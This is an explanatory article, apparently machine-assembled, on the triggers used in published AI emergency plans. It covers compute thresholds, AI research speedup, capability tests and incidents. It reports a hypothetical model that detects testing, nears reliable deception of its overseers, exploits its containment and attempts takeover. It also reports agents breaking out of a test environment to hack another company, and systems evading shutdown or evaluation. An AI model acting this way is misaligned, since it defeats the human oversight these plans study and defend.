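# Triggers in published AI emergency response plans

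## How an emergency plan uses a trigger

An AI emergency response plan sets out what a government, a group of governments or an AI developer will do if an AI system causes severe harm or seems about to. These plans mostly cover two kinds of emergency. In one, people use an AI system to do great damage, for instance by getting its help with a biological weapon. In the other, called loss of control, human oversight no longer constrains the system. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) sets the minimum for an AI catastrophe at dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage, which is a reasonable working definition of severe harm.

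An emergency plan stays inactive until its trigger occurs. Published plans differ widely on what that trigger should be.

In September 2024, scientists and policy experts met in Venice for the third of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The organisers' account, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), lists the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao among the participants, along with the governance scholar Xue Lan. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) calls on each state to develop an authority able to detect and respond to AI incidents, and on those authorities to draw up a global contingency plan together. It also calls on states to agree on "tripwires" and on early-warning thresholds, which are levels of capability at which a model may be about to cross an agreed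 red line. It gives no figures for either.

The Chinese government acted first. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025, as Zhang and colleagues recount, put AI security incidents on the same monitoring list as earthquakes and infectious diseases, and emergency guidelines for generative AI services followed in September. In the United States, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to work on responses to AI incidents. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, argued that uncertainty about the worst scenarios was a reason to improve policymakers' awareness and the speed of response. Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler of the charity Good Ancestors then called for a national plan in Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*, written after the Australian government decided to handle AI incidents within its existing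 crisis framework. They described China as the only country with a national-level plan, and they doubted that cyber arrangements would cover AI, because a model can help someone make a biological weapon without anyone breaching a computer system.

Officials had been active by late 2026, though much of their work concerned reporting or good practice. The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, points out that California, New York and the European Union all require developers to report incidents, while no US federal plan covers what happens once a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. In November, Governor Gavin Newsom of California presented an 85-page plan which, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026), discusses whether a "kill switch" is feasible for AI models that pursue goals no human gave them.

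### Detect, raise the alarm, respond

*Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), a proposal first written for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, gives the simplest account of how an emergency plan works, in three steps. The first step is detection, in which regulators monitor the risks from AI development. They might watch large data centres, audit developers, keep a direct line open to company staff and protect whistleblowers. The second step is the alarm, in which regulators activate the plan if they judge that risk has passed an acceptable level or that a catastrophe is imminent. The third step is the response, in which they contact the developer or the company that supplies its computing power, and have a training run stopped or a deployed model withdrawn.

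Official schemes divide the work into more parts. China's emergency system has four phases: prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes ten voluntary practices that NIST and two US security agencies published in October 2026, which fall under five headings: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. In all these schemes, the trigger belongs between watching and acting. Detection produces a reading, and the trigger is the rule for deciding whether that reading calls for an alarm.

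A trigger is a rule with two parts. The trigger variable is the quantity or event that the plan's users watch, and the threshold is the value at which the plan calls for action. That action is escalation, a move to a higher level of response with more powers, more people or more urgency. Escalation need not mean a shutdown. Under the framework in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026), for example, an incident can lead to full international coordination, to an alert under which countries share information or offer help, or to nothing.

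A trigger is useful only if it leaves time to act. Call the interval between the trigger firing and serious harm the lead time, L. Let A be the time the alarm takes to reach someone with authority to act, and R the time that person needs to carry out the response. Then the plan can prevent the harm only if

A + R < L.

A trigger is therefore early or late only relative to a given response. Miotti wants regulators to hold drills every few months in which they actually withdraw a deployed model for a few minutes, partly to find out how long that takes. Such a drill measures A + R, which may be large. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Building AI Surge Capacity* warns that days matter in a crisis, but the US government typically needs months to hire the outside specialists it would want. L, by contrast, may be small. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road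 Map*, participants in a NIST workshop feared that automated attacks and failures of AI agents could unfold faster than people can respond.

The other important property is observability, meaning whether a government can measure the trigger variable without relying on the developer's word. Miotti's list of detection methods includes inspectors who monitor a data centre and can take their own measurements, but also a phone line to a company's executives, through which the government learns only what the company tells it.

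### A threshold of one

Public health offers a trigger that needs hardly any judgement at the moment of use. Under the International Health Regulations, the binding rules by which countries report outbreaks to the World Health Organization (WHO), officials normally have to weigh each event. WHO's *Notification and other reporting requirements under the IHR (2005)* explains the procedure. National authorities have 48 hours to assess an urgent event against four criteria:

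- whether its impact on public health is serious;
- whether it is unusual or unexpected;
- whether it might spread internationally;
- whether other countries might restrict travel or trade because of it.

If the event meets at least two of them, the authorities must notify WHO within 24 hours.

Countries must report even a single case of smallpox to WHO immediately, whatever the context and without going through the assessment. The same rule applies to a few other diseases, including SARS. The trigger variable is the number of cases, and the threshold is one. The UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005*, a protocol updated in September 2025 to reflect the latest amendments, keeps this rule and sets a reporting deadline of 24 hours after the case is confirmed.

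The regulations' annex, the *Decision Instrument for the Assessment and Notification of Events*, shows the reason for the rule. It classes any such case as unusual or unexpected and possibly serious, so notification follows. Because the annex answers these questions in advance, nobody has to answer them under pressure, which saves up to two days. A mistaken report does limited damage because the first escalation, notification, opens a confidential conversation between WHO and the country concerned.

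WHO also gets information from countries other than the affected one. They must report evidence of risks outside their own territory within 24 hours, for instance when an infected traveller arrives. This partly achieves observability.

The comparison with AI has limits. Doctors have a laboratory test for smallpox and long experience of its effects, but no test or body of experience is as well established for dangerous AI systems. A smallpox case also means that one patient has already been harmed, even though it comes early in a possible epidemic. Writers on AI emergencies often want a pre-harm trigger, which is harder to design because it must fire before anyone has confirmed any harm.

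### Five variables, from input to harm

The published plans use five trigger variables, which fall in a rough order from what goes into an AI system to the damage it causes.

The first trigger is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A developer can estimate it before the training run starts. Legislators still use this measure. The bills that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in Congress in September 2026 would pause advanced AI development, and the House version generally applies to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

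AI research speedup is how many times faster AI research proceeds because AI systems do part of it. The worry is that each generation of systems will help to build the next one sooner, creating a feedback loop. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) imagine a company whose research runs two to three times faster with one generation of AI and ten times faster with the next, until nobody can control the process. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, proposed a legal speed limit on this kind of self-improvement in November 2026. The limit might include a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help to develop its successor.

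A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a particular model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping to build a weapon. Developers already use these tests in frontier safety policies, which commit them to specific precautions once a model reaches set capability thresholds. Zhang and colleagues propose that China make such policies compulsory.

A model may have a dangerous ability and never use it, but signs of lost control concern what systems do, in tests or in ordinary use. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report for the US think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, gives as examples a system that gets round a shutdown mechanism to finish its task and one that changes its behaviour to evade evaluation. It arranges the evidence in five warning levels. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss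 of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, covers the same class of events.

The last variable is observed incidents. Some cause confirmed harm, and others are near misses, which could have caused serious harm but did not. A plan that counts near misses can still have a trigger that comes before harm, even this late in the sequence.

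The order suggests a trade-off. Signals near the start should leave the most time to act but are weak evidence of danger, since a very large training run may well produce a harmless model. Signals near the end are clear but may come too late to be useful. Miotti firmly favours early action, arguing that waiting for a risk to materialise makes no sense when the risk is extinction. By contrast, *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, a commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that US state governors should not gain emergency powers because of public anxiety or a laboratory's internal warning without independent scrutiny. It prefers to base those powers on a finding about a specific kind of incident, such as an AI-based disruption of the power grid, made by a technical body independent of the company involved.

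These positions are partly compatible, because the right trigger depends on the response it sets off. If crossing a threshold only leads to more testing, false alarms do little harm and an early, crude signal is enough. The IDAIS signatories took this approach, proposing only limited testing for models below an early-warning threshold and much stricter assurance for those above it. Cato's demand for verified findings is more convincing when the response is to shut down a service that millions of people use.

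The trade-off also might not hold. An early signal might turn out to be informative, or a late one might still leave enough time. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke out of a test environment and hacked into another company, Hugging Face. Incidents like this make it possible to check whether the trade-off holds.

### The plans and their thresholds

The plans differ in audience and authority. Only the guidelines from TC260, a Chinese standards committee, are official.

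| Plan | Year | Intended user | Main trigger | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | 2023, revised version 2025 | Several governments, with one country starting | Training compute | Advocacy proposal |
| Wasil and colleagues | 2024 | One government (United States) | AI research speedup | Academic proposal |
| TC260 emergency guidelines | 2025 | Developers and service providers in China | Incidents, graded by severity | Official guidance |
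| Zhang and colleagues | 2025 | One government (China) and its developers | Capability test results | Academic proposal |
| Somani and colleagues | 2025 | Governments and developers | Signs of lost control | Think-tank report |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | 2026 | Policymakers and researchers | Signs of lost control | Think-tank report |
| *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* | 2026 | Several governments | Observed incidents | Academic proposal |

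Some of these plans set a threshold, while others only call for one. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* is among the more definite. One of its routes to full escalation is an incident that reaches the fourth level of severity or higher and spreads across borders. Wasil and colleagues recommend that the US government identify "red-lines" or "triggers" for its emergency plans, but don't specify any themselves. RAND's report also finds that thresholds are missing. Zhang and colleagues would have the regulator require developers to write thresholds into their own policies.

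A plan can include a numerical threshold but give none for its emergency trigger. Miotti proposes a standing ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP outside a single international institution. The emergency alarm in the same proposal goes off when risk exceeds "an acceptable threshold", which is not quantified.

A trigger can specify a number that no one can measure. Anthropic has drafted a federal bill that would let a court halt a model posing a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Because that harm would not have happened yet, someone would have to forecast it and persuade a judge.

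The wording around a threshold can matter as much as its value. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before Congress, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents, which companies would have to report within 15 days. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only incidents that occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing" and involve systems offered to third parties. The breach, however, began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

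## Training compute: the 2023 "Taking Control" proposal

Advanced AI systems need thousands of costly, specialised chips, and Miotti treats that hardware as the point at which governments can control AI development. *Taking control* divides that development into three bands by the amount of compute used in training.

"Taking Control" proposes a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a level that Miotti calls the moratorium threshold and describes as around the size of ChatGPT. Only the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) would be exempt. MAGIC is a proposed international body for research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses people at most intellectual work. Miotti also proposes a lower danger threshold but gives no figure for it. A company could train a system between the two thresholds only if it convinced a national regulator certified by MAGIC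 that the risk of extinction was acceptably low. Below the danger threshold, where Miotti expects most AI development to stay, companies could carry on as before.

MAGIC would bring together scientists from every member country at a closed site with an isolated network. Its main task would be to learn how to control very capable systems. It would also set and revise the moratorium threshold, and maintain the emergency system for halting AI development elsewhere. This puts a lot of trust in a single institution, because it would both run the riskiest experiments and operate the emergency system.

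Miotti expected one major country to act before MAGIC existed, starting with its own compute cap, a government register of every project above a certain amount of compute, and a small team to watch for danger. A treaty would follow, with most of the main AI powers signing within a year of the 2023 summit, but three years later there is no such treaty.

### Supervision first, alarm later

The emergency procedure in "Taking Control", which Miotti calls a "kill switch", depends on officials' judgement of the risk. Miotti has in mind evidence that a system can develop biological weapons or escape human control. Crossing a compute threshold does not in itself trigger the procedure. A developer that passes the danger threshold comes under supervision, and one that passes the moratorium threshold breaks a ban.

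In one drill suggested in "Taking Control", regulators would imagine that a new way of prompting ChatGPT lets users carry out highly dangerous cyberattacks. No training compute threshold could catch such an emergency, because the danger would appear only after training had ended.

Compute does help with detection, because with the register officials would know which few companies to watch and whom to call if they needed a run stopped. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also treats compute and emergency response separately, listing trends in the compute that frontier AI requires as one open question and a suitable emergency response plan as another.

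### Calculating training compute

Training compute is the product of four numbers:

C = N × S × U × T

N is the number of chips, S is the peak speed of each chip in operations per second, and T is the length of the run in seconds. U is utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips actually reach. It is below 1 because the chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other.

Take 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second. That is roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put at 989 trillion. At 40% utilisation the cluster performs

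10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second.

At 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, reaching 10²⁵ FLOP takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. Passing Miotti's threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP takes just under three days.

A developer can estimate all four numbers in advance, so a rule can require notice before the run begins. A regulator who waited for the run to cross the threshold would have 29 days to prepare with this cluster, but only three if the developer used 100,000 chips.

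Utilisation is the least certain of the four numbers. Scher and colleagues say that a run of 10²² FLOP takes 16 H100s around one week. At the chip speed they give, the formula yields a week if the chips run at their peak throughout, and 18 days at 40% utilisation. An inspector who knew the number of chips and the dates of a run could still misjudge its compute by a factor of two or more.

### What an outsider could see

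A run like the one above would leave physical traces. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a comparison of eight proposals for international AI agreements, estimates that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts continuously. A data centre of that size usually has cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look odd on a building of about 2,000 square metres. One program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every facility above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed every one below. Electricity records would also show the steady load, but cryptocurrency mines, smelters and large hospitals have similar loads.

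Chip purchases are a second source of evidence. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. But knowing who owns the chips doesn't reveal where they are or who is using them. Epoch AI's search for large data centres has so far located facilities holding about 15% of the chips. Some developers mainly rent from cloud companies (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026), so an investigator would also need the cloud contracts.

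From this information, an outsider can work out how large a training run a facility could support, but not what its chips are doing. A cluster might be training one model, answering millions of users or running hundreds of small experiments. Epoch AI reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. To distinguish these uses, a government needs inspectors, monitoring equipment or a report from the developer.

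Training runs also quickly become harder to detect by satellite as they get smaller. By the same formula, 1,000 chips would reach Miotti's 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days. They would draw about one megawatt, and their cooling equipment would resemble that of hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A month-long run at 10²⁵ FLOP is therefore near the limit of what satellites can reliably find, and one at the *Taking control* cap is well below it. These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

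### Other thresholds and what they set off

Governments have mostly used training compute to decide which developers must give them information, and none of the rules described here treats crossing a threshold as an emergency. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must then meet extra requirements, such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents. According to *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026), California and New York also use 10²⁶ in their laws.

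The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, goes much further. Anyone planning a run above 10²² FLOP would have to send the treaty's technical body the training code, the data and an estimate of the total compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the technical body could order a pause if monitoring revealed worrying abilities or behaviour. The treaty would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. It would also ban more than 10²³ FLOP of further training on models that predate it, since many of those are already public and governments cannot recall them. A country that discovered a run above the thresholds would have to report and halt it, which comes close to making compute an emergency trigger.

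*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "pause button" that would block training runs above a critical threshold, either by restricting access to chips or by building the limit into data-centre hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten collect its figure and those of other proposals, including *A Narrow Path*, a plan by Miotti and others.

| Rule or proposal | Training compute (FLOP) | What crossing it sets off |
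|---|---|---|
| US executive order (2023, rescinded 2025) | 10²⁶ | Report to the federal government |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Presumption of systemic risk, with extra duties |
| California and New York laws | 10²⁶ | Duties for developers of frontier models |
| *Taking control* (Miotti) | No figure | Developer must show a regulator that the system is safe |
| *Taking control* (Miotti) | 10²⁴ | Ban outside MAGIC |
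| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁵ | Licence |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ | Ban |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² | Prior approval and monitoring |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | Ban |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 10²⁵ | Ban |

The compute thresholds in the proposed bans differ by up to a factor of 1,000, and Miotti contributed to plans at both ends of the range. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so the gap equals more than four years of growth at that rate.

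Nobody has derived any of these numbers from a measurement of danger. In support of 10²⁴, Miotti cites the strong exam results of existing models and forecasts that AGI is near, which are reasons for a low cap but not for that specific one. *Taking control* mistakenly warns that setting the threshold too low would allow AGI outside MAGIC, but setting it too high would do that. Scher and colleagues call their figures guesses. They chose 10²⁴ because it is a little below the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, and because they don't expect systems of that size to be dangerous with current methods.

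### How well compute tracks capability

Scher and colleagues would rather limit training based on what the resulting system can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training it. They settle for limiting compute because operations can be counted. They add that a numerical cap leaves less room for dispute, and cite the 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons.

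For some years compute was also a fair guide to capability, at least within one company. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each new GPT model from OpenAI was roughly 100 times larger than the one before, and GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the trend. The trend broke in 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 probably took less compute than GPT-4.5, although it did better on many useful tasks such as coding and search.

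Developers train a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text by training on an enormous collection of it. In post-training, developers shape the model for particular uses, for instance by rewarding it for solving problems correctly. Until recently, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024, new methods for teaching models to reason made post-training far more productive. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its example, a model that would have needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training now needs $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training. Epoch AI stresses that these numbers are rough and that the saving varies between benchmarks.

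How much this weakens a threshold depends on where the threshold is set. Transformer's figures put GPT-4 at around 10²⁵ FLOP, and an OpenAI engineer quoted in Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* says the company was aiming for another tenfold jump with GPT-4.5, to around 10²⁶. If a developer could reach the same ability with a tenth of that compute, the model would still be well above Miotti's 10²⁴ threshold but would fall below the 10²⁶ threshold in the California and New York laws.

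According to Epoch AI, most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than that but did not clearly outperform its rivals. A regulator who used compute to rank models by capability in 2025 would have put some of them in the wrong order.

Epoch AI expected this to be temporary. It reasoned that post-training had taken little compute to expand only because it started so small, and that once it took up a large part of the budget, total compute would have to rise again. GPT-6 would then probably use more than GPT-4.5. In November 2026, OpenAI published figures that track perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen, where lower is better. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), reads them as showing little change in pretraining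 from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and a large improvement since. The figures are consistent with Epoch AI's forecast but cannot confirm it, because better algorithms can also lower perplexity, so the figures don't show how many operations the newer models took.

Training compute is difficult to measure partly because it is unclear what to count. Epoch AI counts only the final training run, but thinks the total compute used to develop GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5. It also asks how to treat a small model that learns from text written by a larger one. Counting the larger model's training may put the small model over the threshold, while excluding it lets a developer transfer much of the benefit of a large training run to a model with very little counted compute. MIRI's draft treaty counts every process that adjusts a model's parameters, including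 reinforcement learning. This covers post-training but does not address learning from another model's text.

None of these definitions counts inference compute, the operations a finished model performs when someone uses it. Models can often solve harder problems by working on them for longer, so two models with equal training compute may differ greatly in what they can do. Scher and colleagues accept that the trend toward using more inference compute could weaken their treaty if governments wait too long to adopt it.

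Training runs split across several sites are also harder to measure from outside. The engineer whom Lockwood quotes says that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several clusters because no single one had enough compute. An observer watching only one site would have underestimated the run. A legal threshold based on a run's total compute still works, but an outside observer has to work out which sites belong together to measure that total.

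### Lowering the threshold

Defenders of compute thresholds usually argue that governments can revise them. Miotti assigns revisions to MAGIC because new techniques make systems more powerful for the same compute. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately in an urgent case. The change could last up to 30 days, after which the United States and China would both have to agree to it.

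The necessary changes would be large. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If an ability needs C₀ operations today, then after t years it needs

C₀ ÷ 3ᵗ.

Over three years, the required compute falls by a factor of 27. A cap set at 10²⁴ FLOP in October 2023 would now have to be about 4 × 10²² FLOP to stop equally capable systems. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the required compute by a factor of about seven on its own, according to the same research.

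Each reduction in the threshold makes violations easier to hide. Suppose a dangerous run takes 10,000 H100s for a month, as in the earlier example. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, 1,000 chips would be enough after about two years and 100 after about four, even if chips got no faster. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a facility with 100 H100s fits inside a 12-metre container and looks unremarkable from outside. They conclude that finding hidden facilities is the first part of enforcement to fail as thresholds fall. Chips already under inspection remain controllable, because inspectors can monitor each one whatever the threshold is.

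Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would give countries 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s into declared facilities. It would also restrict research into better algorithms, so that the compute needed to reach a given capability stops falling. They concede that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea. But they expect that without the restriction, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they don't think governments should monitor those. Lowering the compute threshold as algorithms improve therefore works for a few years, and after that it depends on controls far more intrusive than a compute cap.

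A fixed threshold, by contrast, covers more and more ordinary models over time, while equally capable models that use compute efficiently stay below it. By Epoch AI's estimates, xAI's Grok-3 was the first model to pass 10²⁶ FLOP, in February 2025. If trends continue, Epoch AI projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

A better defence is to use compute only to select systems for closer review, and to rely on other evidence for anything more drastic. Miotti's middle band already works this way, since developers in it must supply evidence of safety. Capability tests are the most common second signal. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as another in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026). He wants developers to agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before exceeding it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI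 reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

Perplexity reflects efficiency gains that a count of operations misses. For that reason, a staff member at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, called it "directionally much better than just compute" in a personal comment quoted by Mowshowitz. Mowshowitz agrees that it is useful but objects that it leaves out post-training, and that scores from different companies are hard to compare because companies divide text into units differently. Microsoft could place its own model on OpenAI's scale only because it had access to OpenAI's test data and divided text in the same way. A government would need similar access. It can partly check a developer's compute from chip sales, power use and satellite images, but it can learn a model's perplexity only by testing the model or relying on the developer's report.

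## AI research speedup: a 2024 plan for the US government

AI systems now do part of the research that lets developers get more from the same training compute. In July 2024, Wasil and colleagues imagined three emergencies in a paper written for the US federal government. The first is a runaway acceleration of AI research. In the others, a foreign state steals a powerful model, and a developer releases a model that helps people make biological weapons.

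### From two times faster to ten

The story follows one company through two generations of AI. The first is an assistant that suggests experiments and writes much of the code for them, which makes research two to three times faster. An early estimate puts the speedup from the second at tenfold, and many of the company's researchers already feel that explosive growth has begun.

The company's tests show that the new model can tell when people are testing it, is close to being able to deceive its overseers reliably, and can find unknown flaws in the software that confines it. The safety team asks for a slowdown or a pause. The company's leaders refuse because they fear that a less careful rival will build a similar system, and because they want the model's help in making AI controllable.

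The company then hands more of the work over to the model. Nobody checks some of the experiments, and the people who check the others lack the time or knowledge to judge the model's suggestions. Within a few days to a few months, the model far surpasses the best human scientists. By then, earlier versions of it have designed most of the security meant to contain it. The model wins the executives' trust with real breakthroughs, obtains more computing power and eventually tries to take over.

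Wasil and colleagues concede that this takeover is unlikely. They claim only that the assumptions behind it are plausible, for instance that AI doing AI research could sharply accelerate progress, and that capabilities could grow faster than the means of controlling them. The speedup figures are also details of the story. Wasil and colleagues do not derive them from data or propose any of them as a trigger.

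According to the plan, the best time to intervene is before the rapid acceleration in AI research that it calls an intelligence explosion. Afterwards, officials would face a system that might understand its own safeguards better than they do. They would also have less time, because at ten times the normal pace, AI research would make ten months of ordinary progress during one month of government deliberation. A plan that waits for a large speedup therefore needs a much faster alarm and response.

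### Five ways to find out

The researchers whose work a speedup changes are best placed to notice it. Wasil and colleagues propose that officials regularly interview researchers at the three to five leading developers, perhaps every month, and ask how much AI is accelerating their work. They also recommend a whistleblower hotline whose staff can recognise an AI emergency, because in the paper's story some employees are alarmed but don't know whom to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously.

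Government institutes could test whether models score highly on AI research tasks. They would need access to the models that developers use internally, and in 2024 developers decided whether to grant it.

Company reports were more formal. President Biden's executive order, since rescinded, required developers to share the results of their safety tests. But Wasil and colleagues pointed out that a company did not have to report a worrying ability it noticed outside a formal test.

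The remaining route is open-source intelligence. Officials would follow forums and newsletters where people discuss AI breakthroughs, and look for sudden purchases of hardware. This is the only one of the five routes that does not depend on a developer or its staff, but it is the least likely to reveal how fast a company's research is moving.

A warning then has to reach someone with authority. Wasil and colleagues worry that a junior official might not know whom to tell, and that a senior one might not see why a better research assistant threatens national security. They want a dedicated AI emergency office that can alert the president and his national security advisers. Monthly interviews could still be too slow, since in their fastest scenario the model surpasses human scientists within days.

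In the first 48 hours after detecting an intelligence explosion, the government would halt further development of the dangerous system, secure its weights and convene experts in AI and national security. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run a copy that no government can recall. Over the following weeks to years, the paper predicts that the United States would nationalise this kind of development and explore a verifiable agreement with China. It leaves for future work what information and powers officials would need to shut down a data centre quickly.

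### What "speedup" can mean

Halting a company's most important project is drastic, so officials would need to know exactly what had sped up. The easiest figure to collect is the share of code that AI writes. At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026 (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*). But Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed in October 2025 that even a 90% share would make engineers less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce low-value code.

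Another measure is the share of tasks that AI leads. It covers more than coding, but it still has to be converted into a gain in speed. Suppose AI does a share p of the work s times as fast as people did, while the rest continues at the old pace. Work that used to take one month now takes (1 − p) + p ÷ s months, so the overall speedup is

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s).

Anthropic estimates that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026. Even if Claude did that work instantly, the overall speedup would be only 1 ÷ (1 − 0.26), or about 1.35.

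| Share of work AI does | Overall speedup if AI takes no time | Overall speedup if AI is five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 | 1.26 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.7 |
| 67% | 3 | 2.1 |
| 80% | 5 | 2.8 |
| 90% | 10 | 3.6 |

Under these assumptions, the tenfold speedup in the 2024 story requires AI to take over at least 90% of the work. This is an example of Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a process that don't speed up come to dominate the total time. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a case at Anthropic, where Claude produced so much code that human review became the bottleneck.

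Actual speedups can be larger than this calculation gives. People may do the remaining 74% faster with AI's help, and AI may do useful work that nobody would have attempted otherwise. A commenter on Redwood Research's site makes the second point, objecting that the share of work done by AI doesn't reflect how AI changes what a company chooses to work on.

A third measure is output per person. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that its engineers each produce eight times as much code per quarter as before. More code does not mean proportionally faster progress, partly because researchers also need computing power to run experiments. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, published in April 2026, Redwood Research guesses that staff would have to work about five times as fast to double the pace of AI progress.

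The overall rate of AI progress matters most for an emergency plan, because it determines how long governments have before more capable systems arrive. But it can change for reasons unrelated to AI doing research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived. A trigger based on the feedback loop therefore has to separate speedup caused by AI from speedup caused by new methods, more people or more chips.

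### The developers' measures

Anthropic's 26% figure comes from its R&D Automation Index, a prototype it introduced in September 2026. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale devised by Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

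Less than 1% of the work was at AL4 in February 2026, and by August more than 90% had reached at least AL3. Anthropic found no area in which Claude had reached AL5. The company compiled the index from internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to rate the work. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that using AI to judge AI's work is a risk and that developers lack a standard method. Another company could publish a higher or lower figure because its records or raters differed.

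Anthropic's frontier safety policy instead sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which the company tests by asking whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the September 2026 documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated the speedup at 1.5 times or more. That estimate had no upper limit, so it could not show whether the speedup had reached 2 times.

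METR published an outside review on 5 November, after Anthropic let it examine internal data and interview staff. METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, METR compares the current pace with that of March 2024 to October 2025, gives a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and attributes most of the acceleration to AI.

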